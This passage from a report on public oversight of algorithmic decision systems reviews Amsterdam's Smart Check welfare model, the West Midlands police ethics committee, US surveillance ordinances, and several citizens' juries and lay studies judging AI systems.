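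In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, for three main reasons:

- **Discrimination.** The model used variables such as year of birth, and the council considered it discriminatory to treat someone's age as a sign of fraud.
- **Privacy.** Only around 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought it disproportionate to process applicants' personal data in this way.
- **Control.** The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

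The model was meant to flag any application that deserved investigation, including some with honest mistakes, so the 3 per cent figure does not show that it would often be wrong. The privacy objection would have applied even to a perfect model, which would still have had to process every applicant's data to find the few who cheated.

Three other reviewers approved the project: the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that there was "too much emotion" in the council for it ever to support Smart Check, and that members feared another scandal. Their fear was reasonable, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after using risk profiles drawn up by an algorithm and wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. Anke van der Vliet, a longstanding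 member, said the council had wanted to know whether Smart Check would help or harm her, but in 2021 the city could offer only projections.

Officials accepted part of the advice. They reduced the number of variables, removed some that might be discriminatory, including age, and took more care to show that they were using personal data responsibly. But they carried on with the project, and their changes addressed only the first objection. The other two concerned whether the city should build such a system at all. The council stopped taking part after about six months.

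### Tests after the council had left

The most useful evidence arrived after the council had given its advice. In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on recent applications, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. None of its 15 variables recorded nationality, but some could be correlated with it.

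The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they bring in a system. The caseworkers' mistakes were also unequal, but in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

To decide whether the model was fair, officials first had to decide how to measure fairness. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the first version:

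| Measure | What it means | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the whole group that the model flags | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the group's flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flags wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Share of people with nothing to investigate whom the model flags | 25.9% | 43.9% |

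Non-Dutch applicants did worse on three of these measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that about 60 per cent of non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled as worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of Dutch applicants. When these rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure, so someone has to choose which measures should be equal.

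Amsterdam's officials chose the false positive share because they wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. The choice was defensible but political. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, later worried that the city had never settled questions such as "What is bias?" as a matter of policy.

The team then retrained the model. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged nearly the same share of both groups. But the gap in the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, grew. So did a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not measured.

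Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register that the model assessed applications better than staff did and treated people more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. City councillors learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. IJmker felt councillors were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

### Two accounts of the pilot

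The city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, from April to August according to the city's page and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The two accounts differ much more on the results.

The city said its evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether the model discriminated. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than before and that its flags were about as likely to be right as the caseworkers' had been. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls the model "both biased and ineffective".

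These accounts of the model's performance are hard to reconcile. If it flagged more people and was right about as often, it must have produced more wrong flags. Lighthouse Reports' account is more convincing here because it is based on counts the city supplied, whereas the city's page gives no figures for the decrease it claims in wrong flags.

It is also unclear what the model was compared with. The joint article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, any claim that the model did better or worse than caseworkers relies on an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

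The journalists can be right that there was a gap between men and women, and the city can also be right that it could not tell whether the model discriminated. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the model flagged 160 of the 1,600 applications, half of those flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22 per cent gap would then mean 44 wrongly flagged women and 36 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a gap at least this large by chance about four times in ten. The city would need around 800 wrong flags, or about ten pilots like this one, to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of this size.

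Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

### How the project ended

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher who had been advising the city, recommended that it stop using Smart Check. He argued that the system inevitably risked automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He had already warned that balancing the model by nationality could leave it unfair to smaller groups, such as women with a migration background, and that this unfairness would be hard to detect. The project team wanted perhaps another 12 months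 to improve the model.

Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city executive member responsible for social affairs, stopped the project because he could not be certain that it would not discriminate. A pilot of this size could hardly have given him that certainty. The city could have avoided this problem by deciding in advance how large a gap between groups it would tolerate and how many cases it needed to measure a gap of that size.

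Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm "very difficult to justify", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. He was anticipating questions from a body that could hold him to account, and such anticipation is one way accountability can work before a system does much harm.

A city council committee received the final evaluation in February 2024. (The city's page gives February 2023, which must be an error because the pilot had not begun by then.) Two parties asked for a technical session, which took place in March, and on 17 April the councillors agreed with his decision.

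The city says on its page that citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development. The Participation Council changed the design, but its part in ending the project is less clear. The city ended the project 20 months after the council told it to, and only after piloting the model on real applicants. If the pilot had gone well, officials might have continued despite the advice.

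The Participation Council no longer existed when councillors confirmed the decision. They had voted on 24 January 2024 to abolish it, after an evaluation found that the arrangement was not working properly. In its official notice, the city government (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) did not mention Smart Check. It said it would consult organisations representing claimants while it prepared a replacement.

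Caseworkers went back to screening applications, although the city's tests had found that caseworkers' mistakes fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. By mid-2025 the city had postponed a promised report on this bias several times. Van der Vliet said that her group had always considered the old process discriminatory too. But the review covered only the new system, so rejecting that system left the old process unchanged. The city estimated that the project had cost about €535,000. IJmker recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

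In an October 2023 letter, the city of Amsterdam still argued that doing without algorithms entirely was neither possible nor desirable, and gave its parking cameras as an example of their benefits (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023).

### The West Midlands police committee

The elected police and crime commissioner for the West Midlands, who oversees the region's force, set up a data ethics committee in 2019. It advises on tools that the force's Data Analytics Lab is developing, such as models that predict reoffending. Its members include academics in law, computer science and philosophy, people from other police bodies, and a few lay members. The committee has no budget or powers of its own, and the chief constable decides whether to use a tool.

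Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing*, evaluated the committee's work. They read its minutes and interviewed 26 people: ten from the committee, six from the lab and the police, and ten from community groups. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, and Claire Paterson-Young is a member. Colleagues with no direct link to the committee analysed the interviews with its members and the lab, but the evaluation is still not fully independent, so its favourable conclusions deserve more caution than its criticisms.

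The committee meets every three months. The lab sends papers, presents its projects with a senior officer and answers questions. The members then deliberate in private. They can advise the force to approve a project, approve it with minor or major changes, or reject it. They can also ask for more information or advise on whether to continue with a policy already in use. Some projects reach the committee as early ideas and others when they are nearly ready.

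Members have often lacked information about what officers would do with a tool's results, and in July 2021 they complained that they could not judge a model's ethics without it. Lab staff told the researchers that they did not control how officers used their work. One police interviewee suggested that the committee spend less time on data science and more on questioning the officers who wanted the tool. That seems sensible, since a prediction that leads to an offer of support raises different concerns from one that leads to a search.

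### What the police changed

The committee's most visible success concerned Most Serious Violence, a national project to predict who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. Its developers reported a figure of 54 per cent for its predictions, and the committee repeatedly told them this was not good enough. A coding error later came to light, and the true figure was much lower. The developers shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections. Members had not found the error themselves; they objected because they thought even the claimed performance was too poor for the police to act on.

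The committee also changed a model that predicts which known offenders will go on to commit more harmful crimes. Members worried about its use of stop-and-search records, because police search some groups disproportionately often. The lab removed records of searches that had found nothing. A police interviewee said removing the disputed data had not made the model less accurate. When members asked whether the remaining data could indirectly reveal a person's ethnicity, the lab checked and reported that it could not.

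The committee may have missed a later problem with the same model. In November 2022 it received an evaluation which found that the model classified 92 per cent of cases correctly, but that only 38 per cent of the people it flagged as likely to commit high-harm crime went on to do so. That share had fallen since the first tests, but Oswald and colleagues found no comment on the fall in the committee's minutes. The evaluation also found that the staff who manage offenders seldom used the predictions. A rebuilt version of the model did much better in early tests.

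Some of the committee's influence comes before meetings. One interviewee from the lab said that staff now warn colleagues when the committee would probably dislike a proposal. This could save time, but it also means that counting rejected projects would understate the committee's effect.

### Advice that outsiders cannot trace

It is difficult to find out how often the police have ignored the committee. Most of its papers and minutes are public, but no public document records whether the police followed its advice on each project. One police interviewee could not remember disregarding any recommendation, but a committee member said that the lab sometimes revised a project without fixing the problem that members had raised. Another member had the impression that the committee was making a difference but could not see it.

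Members also hear little about tools once officers are using them. The lab gives occasional updates, but there is no fixed procedure for bringing a tool back to the committee for another review. One member hoped that no project was going ahead without the committee's knowledge, but "wouldn't want to put my house on it". Approvals with an expiry date and set conditions for a new review, as described earlier, would help.

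Some police interviewees thought the committee had too much influence. One complained that finished tools were going unused while staff waited for the committee's permission, although it could only advise. Another recalled that, when discussing a model involving drones, members questioned whether the police should use drones at all. He thought the chief constable had already settled that. Members replied that they could not judge a tool without considering what it was for. Like these police interviewees, Amsterdam's officials accepted advice on their model's design but treated the decision to build it as their own.

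### Suspects who were never charged

The committee's longest dispute is about people the police have suspected but not charged. The offender tool includes a harm score, based on how recent, frequent and serious a person's crimes are. The score originally used records of people who had been charged, as members had advised. In 2022 an internal evaluation recommended adding suspects, and the committee asked for more details.

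The lab returned with its proposal in June 2024, according to the minutes of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee- Formal Group Meeting* (2024). The lab argued that data on suspects would help officers identify dangerous people sooner, particularly in domestic abuse cases, where victims may withdraw their support before anyone is charged. More people would receive a score, but fewer would be in the highest range. The lab would remove anyone the police had cleared.

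Several members objected that the tool could now include people who had never been charged with a crime, which they said conflicted with the presumption of innocence and might worsen unequal treatment. Others replied that ignoring the data could also lead to serious harm. One pointed to changes in case law and suggested that the police might have a legal duty to use the data. Two members, including Paterson-Young, said they could not ethically approve the project.

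The committee asked for more information. It wanted a safeguard so that suspect data alone could never bring someone under offender management, and it asked the force to consider whether caseloads would rise. Its members had not agreed, but the force had to respond to a specific demand, and readers of the minutes can see why two people dissented. Of the three other projects at the meeting, the committee advised going ahead with two after minor amendments and requested more information about the third.

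### Missing voices and an uncertain future

The committee has few members from the communities that the police deal with most. Most of the ten community representatives the researchers interviewed had not heard of the committee, and one doubted that the researchers would find anyone who had read the minutes. The committee had tried to recruit more diverse members but struggled. Its members are unpaid, and one community representative complained that public bodies often expect people to do such work for free to save money.

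In June 2024 the committee agreed to present its work at existing community meetings first, and perhaps to hold its own later. According to the paper proposing this, existing meetings might reach only people already in contact with the commissioner's office. Oswald and colleagues noted that their interviewees came mainly from advocacy groups, so the evaluation also leaves out many people the tools might affect.

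The police felt that the committee neglected potential victims. One interviewee said that members concentrated on privacy and discrimination and paid less attention to whether a tool would prevent harm. The published minutes explicitly mention the right to life and the right to a fair trial only once each. This suggests that both victims and suspects could have been better represented, though the minutes do not record everything members said.

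Simon Foster, the commissioner, was re-elected in 2024 and wanted to make the committee a core part of his office's work. But in November 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish police and crime commissioners in 2028, so the committee will need support from another body to continue.

### Council votes in American cities

An ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gives elected councillors the power that the Amsterdam and West Midlands reviewers lacked. Oakland and San Diego in California have similar laws. These laws cover technology for watching or tracking people, such as number-plate readers, and would not necessarily apply to a model that screens welfare applications.

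Oakland's 2018 ordinance adds a step before the council votes, in which a Privacy Advisory Commission of residents examines each proposal and makes a recommendation. To approve a technology, the council must find that its benefits outweigh its costs, that the city will protect civil rights, and that no cheaper or less intrusive alternative would work as well. The last condition would have been useful in Amsterdam, where critics thought the money could be better spent.

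San Diego adopted its ordinance in 2022, after residents discovered that the police were using cameras in streetlights the city had promoted as a way to save energy and study traffic. In 2023 the police proposed a new network of streetlight cameras with number-plate readers. The city's Privacy Advisory Board opposed the plan, but the council approved it. As in Amsterdam, the advisory body did not prevail, but in San Diego elected politicians made the decision in a public vote, so residents could hold them responsible at the next election.

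The law also created a lot of work because it covered technology the city already owned. The council gave departments more time to submit that technology for review, and narrowed the law in 2024. Cities could reduce the workload by starting with new and high-risk systems, though older ones would then go unreviewed for longer.

Even a full count of council votes would be hard to interpret. If a council approved every proposal, it might be approving them without real scrutiny, or departments might be improving or dropping weak proposals before the vote, as the West Midlands lab does. Comparing each proposal's first draft with the version the council approved would be more useful.

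### How far the evidence goes

The Amsterdam and West Midlands cases show that outsiders can improve a system and raise serious objections before its builders find the faults. The cases do not show how well these reviewers can tell good systems from bad ones. A panel that opposed every algorithm would also have been right about Smart Check, and de Koning suspected that the Participation Council would never have approved any algorithm. The West Midlands committee has given more varied advice, but nobody has systematically checked how the tools it supported turned out, or whether those it discouraged would have prevented any crimes.

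We also can't know what would have happened without the reviews. Amsterdam's data scientists were already looking for bias, and the developers of Most Serious Violence might have found their coding error anyway. Researchers would need to compare similar projects with and without a review to isolate its effect.

Amsterdam and the West Midlands are also unusually favourable cases for review, because their officials volunteered for scrutiny, published documents and cooperated with people who might embarrass them. Robodebt's officials misled the Ombudsman, and they would probably also have misled an advisory panel that depended on them for information.

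## Can people without technical training judge an AI system?

No mini-public reviewed the systems in Amsterdam or the West Midlands, but researchers have convened several groups of lay people, mostly in Britain, to consider AI decision systems. The results suggest that such groups can give good reasons for accepting or refusing a system once they know how it performs, but are much less able to find out whether the performance figures are right. None of the groups was deciding on a system about to go into use, so the exercises provide evidence of how people reason but little evidence of how much influence they would have.

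### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries, with 18 people in Manchester and 18 in Coventry, spent five days considering whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the juries worked and voted. A patient safety research centre in Manchester commissioned the juries with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which was preparing guidance on the subject.

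The organisers selected 36 jurors from 451 applicants, and most of those selected had come through a job website. They chose jurors to match the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and turned away anyone with expert knowledge or a stake in the outcome. They also matched the jury to public opinion on automation. In a national survey, 64 per cent of adults were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions as the technology improved, as were 23 of the 36 jurors. Each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses.

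The regulator's report, the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), lists the witnesses. One explained the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, and another explained the law. Andre Freitas then argued for putting accuracy first, and Alan Winfield argued for putting explanations first. A panel of three outsiders checked all the material for bias.

The jurors spent the next two days on four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. For each, they chose between the same three imaginary systems. System A followed explicit rules and provided a full explanation of its reasoning. System B, a type of model called a random forest, showed which factors mattered but not how they mattered. System C used deep learning and provided almost no explanation.

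| Scenario | A: 75% accurate, full explanation | B: 85% accurate, partial explanation | C: 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Job shortlisting | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors considered what an explanation would be for. They reasoned that a stroke patient needs the right diagnosis quickly and can ask questions later. One group in Coventry compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, since the winner does not need to know the order in which the balls came out. In recruitment, jurors thought several applicants might suit a job equally well, so accuracy mattered less, and a rejected applicant could learn from the reasons. Some doubted that software could predict reoffending at all and wanted offenders to be able to discuss the decision with the police. No juror thought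 AI decisions should come with an explanation in every context.

In the last scenario, a juror who preferred System A to System C was accepting 20 more wrong decisions in every hundred. This might be worthwhile if explanations help people get mistakes corrected, but appeals would have to correct 20 of System A's 25 errors to match System C. That is a lot to expect, given how stressful Amsterdam's civil servants said appeals could be. This comparison leaves out jurors' other reasons for wanting explanations, such as helping offenders to change.

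It is hard to tell how much the five days changed the jurors' minds, because they voted on the scenarios only after hearing the evidence, and the earlier question about automation was too different to serve as a baseline. *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Jefferson Center, the American organisation that helped run the juries, quotes a Coventry juror who had found AI "absolutely unfamiliar and daunting" and now felt "like quite an expert". The juror's confidence may not mean that they could judge an AI system well.

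The two juries show how much a verdict can depend on who the jurors are. Both followed the same programme with the same facilitators, and they voted similarly in three scenarios. But on recruitment, Manchester's votes split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 jurors chose System B. A government that had convened only the Coventry jury would have thought the public clearly preferred System B.

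### What the jurors had to take on trust

The organisers made up the accuracy figures to make the choice clear. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that a simple model is sometimes as accurate as a complex one, in which case nobody has to give up explanations. Whether a particular system involves a trade-off is a technical question, and the jurors could not check their task's assumption that there was one.

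The ICO also conceded that the material given to jurors may have overemphasized accuracy, and that it left out robustness, which is roughly how well a system works outside the conditions it was tested in. The wording may have led jurors to think as if they were among the majority who would get a correct decision. When the regulator showed the results to people from industry, some wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis. The speakers also differed between scenarios. A patient waiting for a kidney spoke in one of the medical scenarios, but nobody who had been turned down for a job or prosecuted spoke in the others.

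The jurors noticed some weaknesses that specialists worry about. They pointed out that only people well enough for a transplant receive one, so the records would contain little about how sicker patients might have done. The bail research described earlier has the same problem. One juror predicted that doctors using a machine that was nearly always right would stop trusting their own judgment and sometimes follow its mistakes. But people can see that a fault is possible without having any way to tell how large it is. Of the 36 jurors, 33 still chose the unexplained system for kidneys, and nobody raised bias in the stroke scenario.

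The juries voted in 2019, before language models could write a fluent explanation of any decision. Such an explanation may not describe how the model reached the decision, so jurors today would have to ask whether an explanation is true as well as whether they want one. The juries helped to shape the ICO's guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, which the regulator put under review after a new data law took effect in June 2025.

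### Judging a system that an agency had built

In *Better Together?*, an Austrian study unrelated to the Colorado child protection trial of the same name, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) asked 43 people with no technical background whether Austria's public employment agency should use an algorithm to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm used facts such as age, education, nationality and past jobs to sort people into high, medium and low chances, which counsellors would have considered when deciding what help to offer. The system was real, but the agency had shelved it in 2021, after objections about privacy, without ever using it on live cases.

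Twelve participants worked alone and 31 worked in eight groups. Four groups were made up of people who knew the field, such as job counsellors and trainers, two were made up of job-seekers, and two represented the general public. Everyone read a short newspaper-style article and voted privately on whether to deploy the system. They then had about 40 minutes with 36 printed sheets, each answering one question about the system. In that time they answered four factual questions about a fictional job-seeker called Harald, and the groups also made a joint decision. Finally, everyone voted privately again.

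Seven of the eight groups rejected the system. The private votes and test scores, added up here from the individual results in the paper, are more mixed:

| Participants | Against deployment before | Against deployment after | Average correct answers out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counsellors, trainers and others in the field (16) | 11 | 14 | 2.6 |
| Job-seekers (8) | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |
| General public (7) | 6 | 2 | 1.9 |
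| People working alone (12) | 8 | 10 | 3.2 |

These numbers are small and members of a group influenced one another, so the results are weak evidence about job-seekers or counsellors in general. Still, the job-seekers, whom the system would have scored, were less hostile to it than the counsellors, who would have worked with it. Counsellors may have foreseen problems that job-seekers did not, or they may have disliked losing some of their discretion. Either way, an agency should not assume that its staff can represent its clients' views.

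One group of job-seekers jointly rejected the system, although three of its five members voted for it in private. The only group to approve it, four retired volunteers, had begun with three members opposed. One argued that a flawed system was better than facing a counsellor who disliked you, and another thought that AI was coming "whether we like it or not". The last to agree said yes while "leaning towards 'no'". Schmude and colleagues hesitate to call this groupthink, but it was a poor way to reach a decision. A secret ballot after the discussion would at least show the people running a review when a group's agreement is only superficial.

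### Which explanations helped

The retired volunteers had concentrated on the sheets about data and paid little attention to how the system weighted each fact about a person. Those weights mattered more to a group of four staff and volunteers from a charity. One member noticed that the system favoured men over women and counted caring duties only for women. Three of the four had first voted for deployment, and all three changed their minds.

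A concrete comparison also helped another group see at once what the system's numbers meant for people. The group found a sheet about two job-seekers. The system gave a woman with a degree who worked in IT a 30 per cent chance of employment, and a man with only compulsory schooling who worked as a cleaner 52 per cent. Living in her district of the city lowered the woman's score.

Reactions like these are good evidence about whether a system is acceptable, but weak evidence about whether it is accurate. If employers discriminate, a model could correctly predict that the woman will struggle to find work. Participants could still reasonably object to an agency using that prediction to decide how much help she gets. They could not have learned from discussion whether the prediction was correct, because they would have needed to know what happened to people like her.

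People working alone said information on the data was the least helpful. Participants generally valued the sheets on how the system worked and those on its context, such as why the agency wanted it and whether a job-seeker could appeal. Context was the only category that every group and every individual asked to read more about.

Participants did less well on the factual questions. The job-seekers did no better than random guessing, which would have produced an average of about 1.7 correct answers. One of them said she was "too stupid for that", and another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which she understood every word but not the context. No group worked out Harald's exact score, while several of the twelve people working alone did. But eleven of those twelve had been to university, compared with about half of the people in groups, so the comparison does not prove that discussion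 makes people worse at such calculations.

It also does not show that job-seekers cannot judge a system. They had 15 minutes for the questions, and the exact weights were on a sheet they had to ask for. One group of five, including three job trainers, knew and trusted one another. They found the information together and answered every question correctly, although they estimated Harald's score. Schmude and colleagues recommend giving people both time alone, which helps them apply detailed information, and group discussion, where they learn from others' experience. Organisers could also test their explanations on some of the people affected first and rewrite whatever those people cannot use.

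Reviews should not rely on participants' own ratings of how well they understand a system. In the Austrian study, many people said their understanding had improved after reading the sheets, but most rated it no higher than before because they had learned how much more there was to know.

### A jury that could not say no

A jury in Brussels had less freedom than the Austrian participants, who could reject the system outright. It considered an AI system that would decide which homes received electricity during a brownout, when there is too little power for everyone. Pop Stefanija and Heyman, who helped to organise the jury, give an unusually frank account of it in *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026).

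An outside organisation selected 20 jurors from about 100 residents who volunteered. Jurors were paid to attend three eight-hour weekend sessions, but only 14 came to the first, 12 to the second and nine to the last. The volunteers already tended to be interested in AI or civic life, so the remaining jury was probably not very typical of Brussels.

A computer scientist and a legal scholar gave evidence. The jurors wrote stories about good and bad futures with the system, illustrated them with an image generator, and debated which of two fictional households should keep its power. They also produced a list of priorities among households and seven principles. The system should:

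- guarantee everyone's primary needs
- redistribute electricity in favour of disadvantaged people
- never cut anyone off without checking their situation
- exclude certain data that could lead to discrimination
- collect as little data as it can while still working properly
- be open to audit, in ordinary language
- take users' objections into account

The rule on cutting people off is specific enough to build into a system's design or the conditions for its approval. Most of the other rules leave the difficult choices open. Favouring disadvantaged households, for example, requires identifying them, and the jurors did not settle how much personal information the system could use to do so. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the jury's list resembles the abstract principles that expert committees produce, which the jury was supposed to improve on.

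The jurors were not really to blame, because the system did not exist. It had no data, model or deployment plan. They kept asking what information it would use and how it would decide, and the researchers could not tell them. A jury can discuss values at this early stage, but it cannot choose a threshold or weigh errors that nobody has measured.

The organisers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the research project was about AI. One juror objected in a questionnaire that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". Pop Stefanija and Heyman agree that the instruction narrowed the discussion and risked using participants to support a goal chosen in advance. Members of local energy-sharing groups might have suggested other ways to cope with a shortage, but none gave evidence, partly for practical reasons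 and partly because of the organisers' assumptions about who counts as an expert.

This was a serious loss, because lay people are well placed to judge whether to use a system, and doing so takes less technical knowledge than improving one. The discussion came close to that question anyway. Pop Stefanija and Heyman report that the exercise on the two households ended with an unspoken sense that AI might be unable to resolve some of these dilemmas.

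### What people say they need to know

*Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (BritainThinks, 2021) reports on a British study of what the public would want to know when a public body uses an algorithm. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation worked on the study with BritainThinks, a research company, which recruited 36 people with varied backgrounds and levels of trust in institutions. Of these, 32 took part throughout. Over four weeks in spring 2021, participants held online discussions and designed notices for three uses of algorithms: checking number plates in a car park, deciding where to send police officers, and scoring video interviews for public sector jobs.

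The participants knew very little about algorithmic decision-making at the start, and some thought supermarket self-checkouts were an example of it. But they distinguished clearly between the three uses. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust was 7.5 for parking, 4.7 for policing and 3.9 for recruitment. Their trust varied with how likely they thought a bad outcome was and how much harm it would do.

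When participants ranked nine kinds of information, they put how the algorithm works and why the public body uses it first. Technical details came eighth, and the companies involved came last. Contact details came sixth, but participants moved them to the top level when they designed real notices and imagined what they would do if something went wrong. They settled on two layers. A short notice would tell the people affected what the algorithm does, why, and where to ask questions. Everything else would be on a website for anyone who wanted it.

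These are the needs of someone who encounters a system in daily life, but reviewers need more. Participants recognised some of this, asking for evidence from pilots and details of when a human would be involved. Few expected to read the full information, and some came to think it was more important for experts and journalists to have it. One said that without independent scrutiny, "an untrained eye will just assume it's right".

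In the policing example, participants worried that poor data would leave some areas with too few officers, and that criminals would outwit the system. The drawbacks BritainThinks lists do not include the opposite danger, that records of past crime partly reflect where the police had already looked. The West Midlands ethics committee raised a similar concern about stop-and-search records. Participants also felt the policing system was remote from their lives, which may have made them less curious about its faults. People in heavily policed districts might have asked different questions.

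Some participants did not want to hear about risks at all, because it would make them more anxious. An agency can respect that wish in a notice to the public, but not in a briefing for reviewers.

### Do jurors repeat what witnesses tell them?

If lay people depend on experts for their facts, they may simply adopt the experts' opinions, and a jury would then add little to asking the experts directly. The most direct evidence comes from a one-day jury of 12 people in Britain in 2019, which drew up criteria for systems that use personal data. Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, who ran the jury, examined their own influence on the result in *Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (2022), because two of them had been its only expert witnesses.

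The jurors wrote a first list of criteria before hearing from any expert. Kennedy then described five benefits and five risks of such systems. Most of the questions that followed were about the last risk, that people defer to a system because it seems scientific. Afterwards the jurors added six criteria, four of which came directly from that risk. For instance, they now wanted data to inform decisions but not to make them.

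The witness clearly influenced what the jurors thought about, but she had less effect on what they thought was most important. When they ranked all 17 criteria at the end of the morning, none of the six additions was in the top five, which included personal control, transparency and an easy way to opt out. But the requirement for "human fail-safes" reappeared in the afternoon and took the last of five places on their final list. Discussion alone had made the jurors more suspicious of these systems before she spoke.

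The 2019 juries on accuracy and explanation also suggest that jurors weren't simply repeating a witness's view. A juror who had just adopted Freitas's view would have chosen System C in all four scenarios, and one who had adopted Winfield's would have chosen System A. Most jurors chose differently for hospitals than for the police. However, each scenario also had its own speakers, who may have caused part of that difference. The only way to be sure would be to give similar juries different witnesses, which belongs with the stress tests discussed in the next section.

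Witnesses probably have the most power over topics that jurors would not otherwise think of. Kennedy and colleagues' jurors might have left out deference to computers if nobody had mentioned it, and jurors may never ask about a fault in the data if a witness omits it. Facilitators have some of the same power because they choose the words used to record a jury's ideas. Jurors can also act as informal experts. One member of this jury worked in financial services, and the others listened closely when she talked about credit scoring.

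Human oversight is a popular demand, and it shows why jurors need to hear about evidence as well as risks. *Public services need citizen engagement on AI*, a page from the RSA, the British charity that ran several earlier juries, reports that participants who considered stop-and-search decisions also wanted a "human in the loop". But in the experiments described earlier, people often missed a system's mistakes. Jurors are entitled to demand a human check because they think a person should take responsibility, but if they want it to catch errors, somebody should show them how many errors the agency's staff catch.

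### Which questions to give a lay group

A review can use these strengths by separating questions about what is acceptable from questions about what is true. The division is imperfect, but it is a practical place for reviewers to start.

| Question | Who should answer it | What the lay group needs |
|---|---|---|
| Should the agency use software for this purpose? | The lay group | The alternatives, including doing nothing, and freedom to refuse |
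| How many wrong flags are worth accepting to catch one more real case? | The lay group | Numbers of people, by group, and what a mistake does to them |
| What conditions should apply? | The lay group, with advice on whether each condition works | Results from tests with the agency's own staff |
| Do the records give a fair picture of the people concerned? | Independent analysts with access to the data | A plain account of who is missing and which way that tilts the results |
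| Could the result be due to chance? | Statisticians | The range of plausible results, not just one figure |

An invented example shows why the fourth question is hard for a jury. Suppose a benefits agency serves two districts, each with 1,000 claimants and 30 irregular claims. Officers have checked 500 randomly chosen claims in the north and 100 in the south, and found 15 irregular claims in the north and three in the south. A chart of known cases would show five times as many irregular claims in the north, and a model trained on data that counts every unchecked claim as sound would rate people who live there as more likely to make irregular claims.

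Every number on that chart would be correct, and a jury could study it at length without finding the fault. The fault becomes obvious once someone asks how many claims the agency checked in each district, because the rate per claim checked is 3 per cent in both. Anyone can understand that answer, but knowing to ask the question takes experience. If the agency had kept no record of its checks, even an analyst might not be able to recover the true rates.

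The jury therefore needs a technical witness who can examine the data and does not work for the agency or the supplier. Ideally, someone other than the agency would choose this witness, and jurors could call others if they were dissatisfied. Two witnesses who argue opposite sides, as in Manchester and Coventry, are useful for a dispute about values but less so when both accept the same faulty figures.

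Jurors should be given error figures as numbers of people. If they are told only that a stroke system is 95 per cent accurate, they cannot tell whether it misses strokes or sends healthy people for treatment, and these mistakes have very different consequences. For the benefits tool described earlier, a jury could compare how many applications each threshold catches, misses and wrongly sends for investigation. It could then hear from someone who had been through such an investigation. Jurors should also consider the decision from the position of a person the system gets wrong, which the ICO's juries may have spent too little time doing.

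If the technical witness finds the figures unreliable, the jury should be free to stop and send the proposal back. Asking the jury to pick the least bad threshold would only make the figures look more trustworthy than they are.

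## How can a review process be stress-tested?

A jury can have independent witnesses, clear figures and the freedom to refuse, and still approve a bad system. In a real review, people rarely learn the right answer until much later, if at all. In a stress test, organisers either give juries a case to which the organisers already know the answer, or change one thing about the review and see whether the verdict changes.

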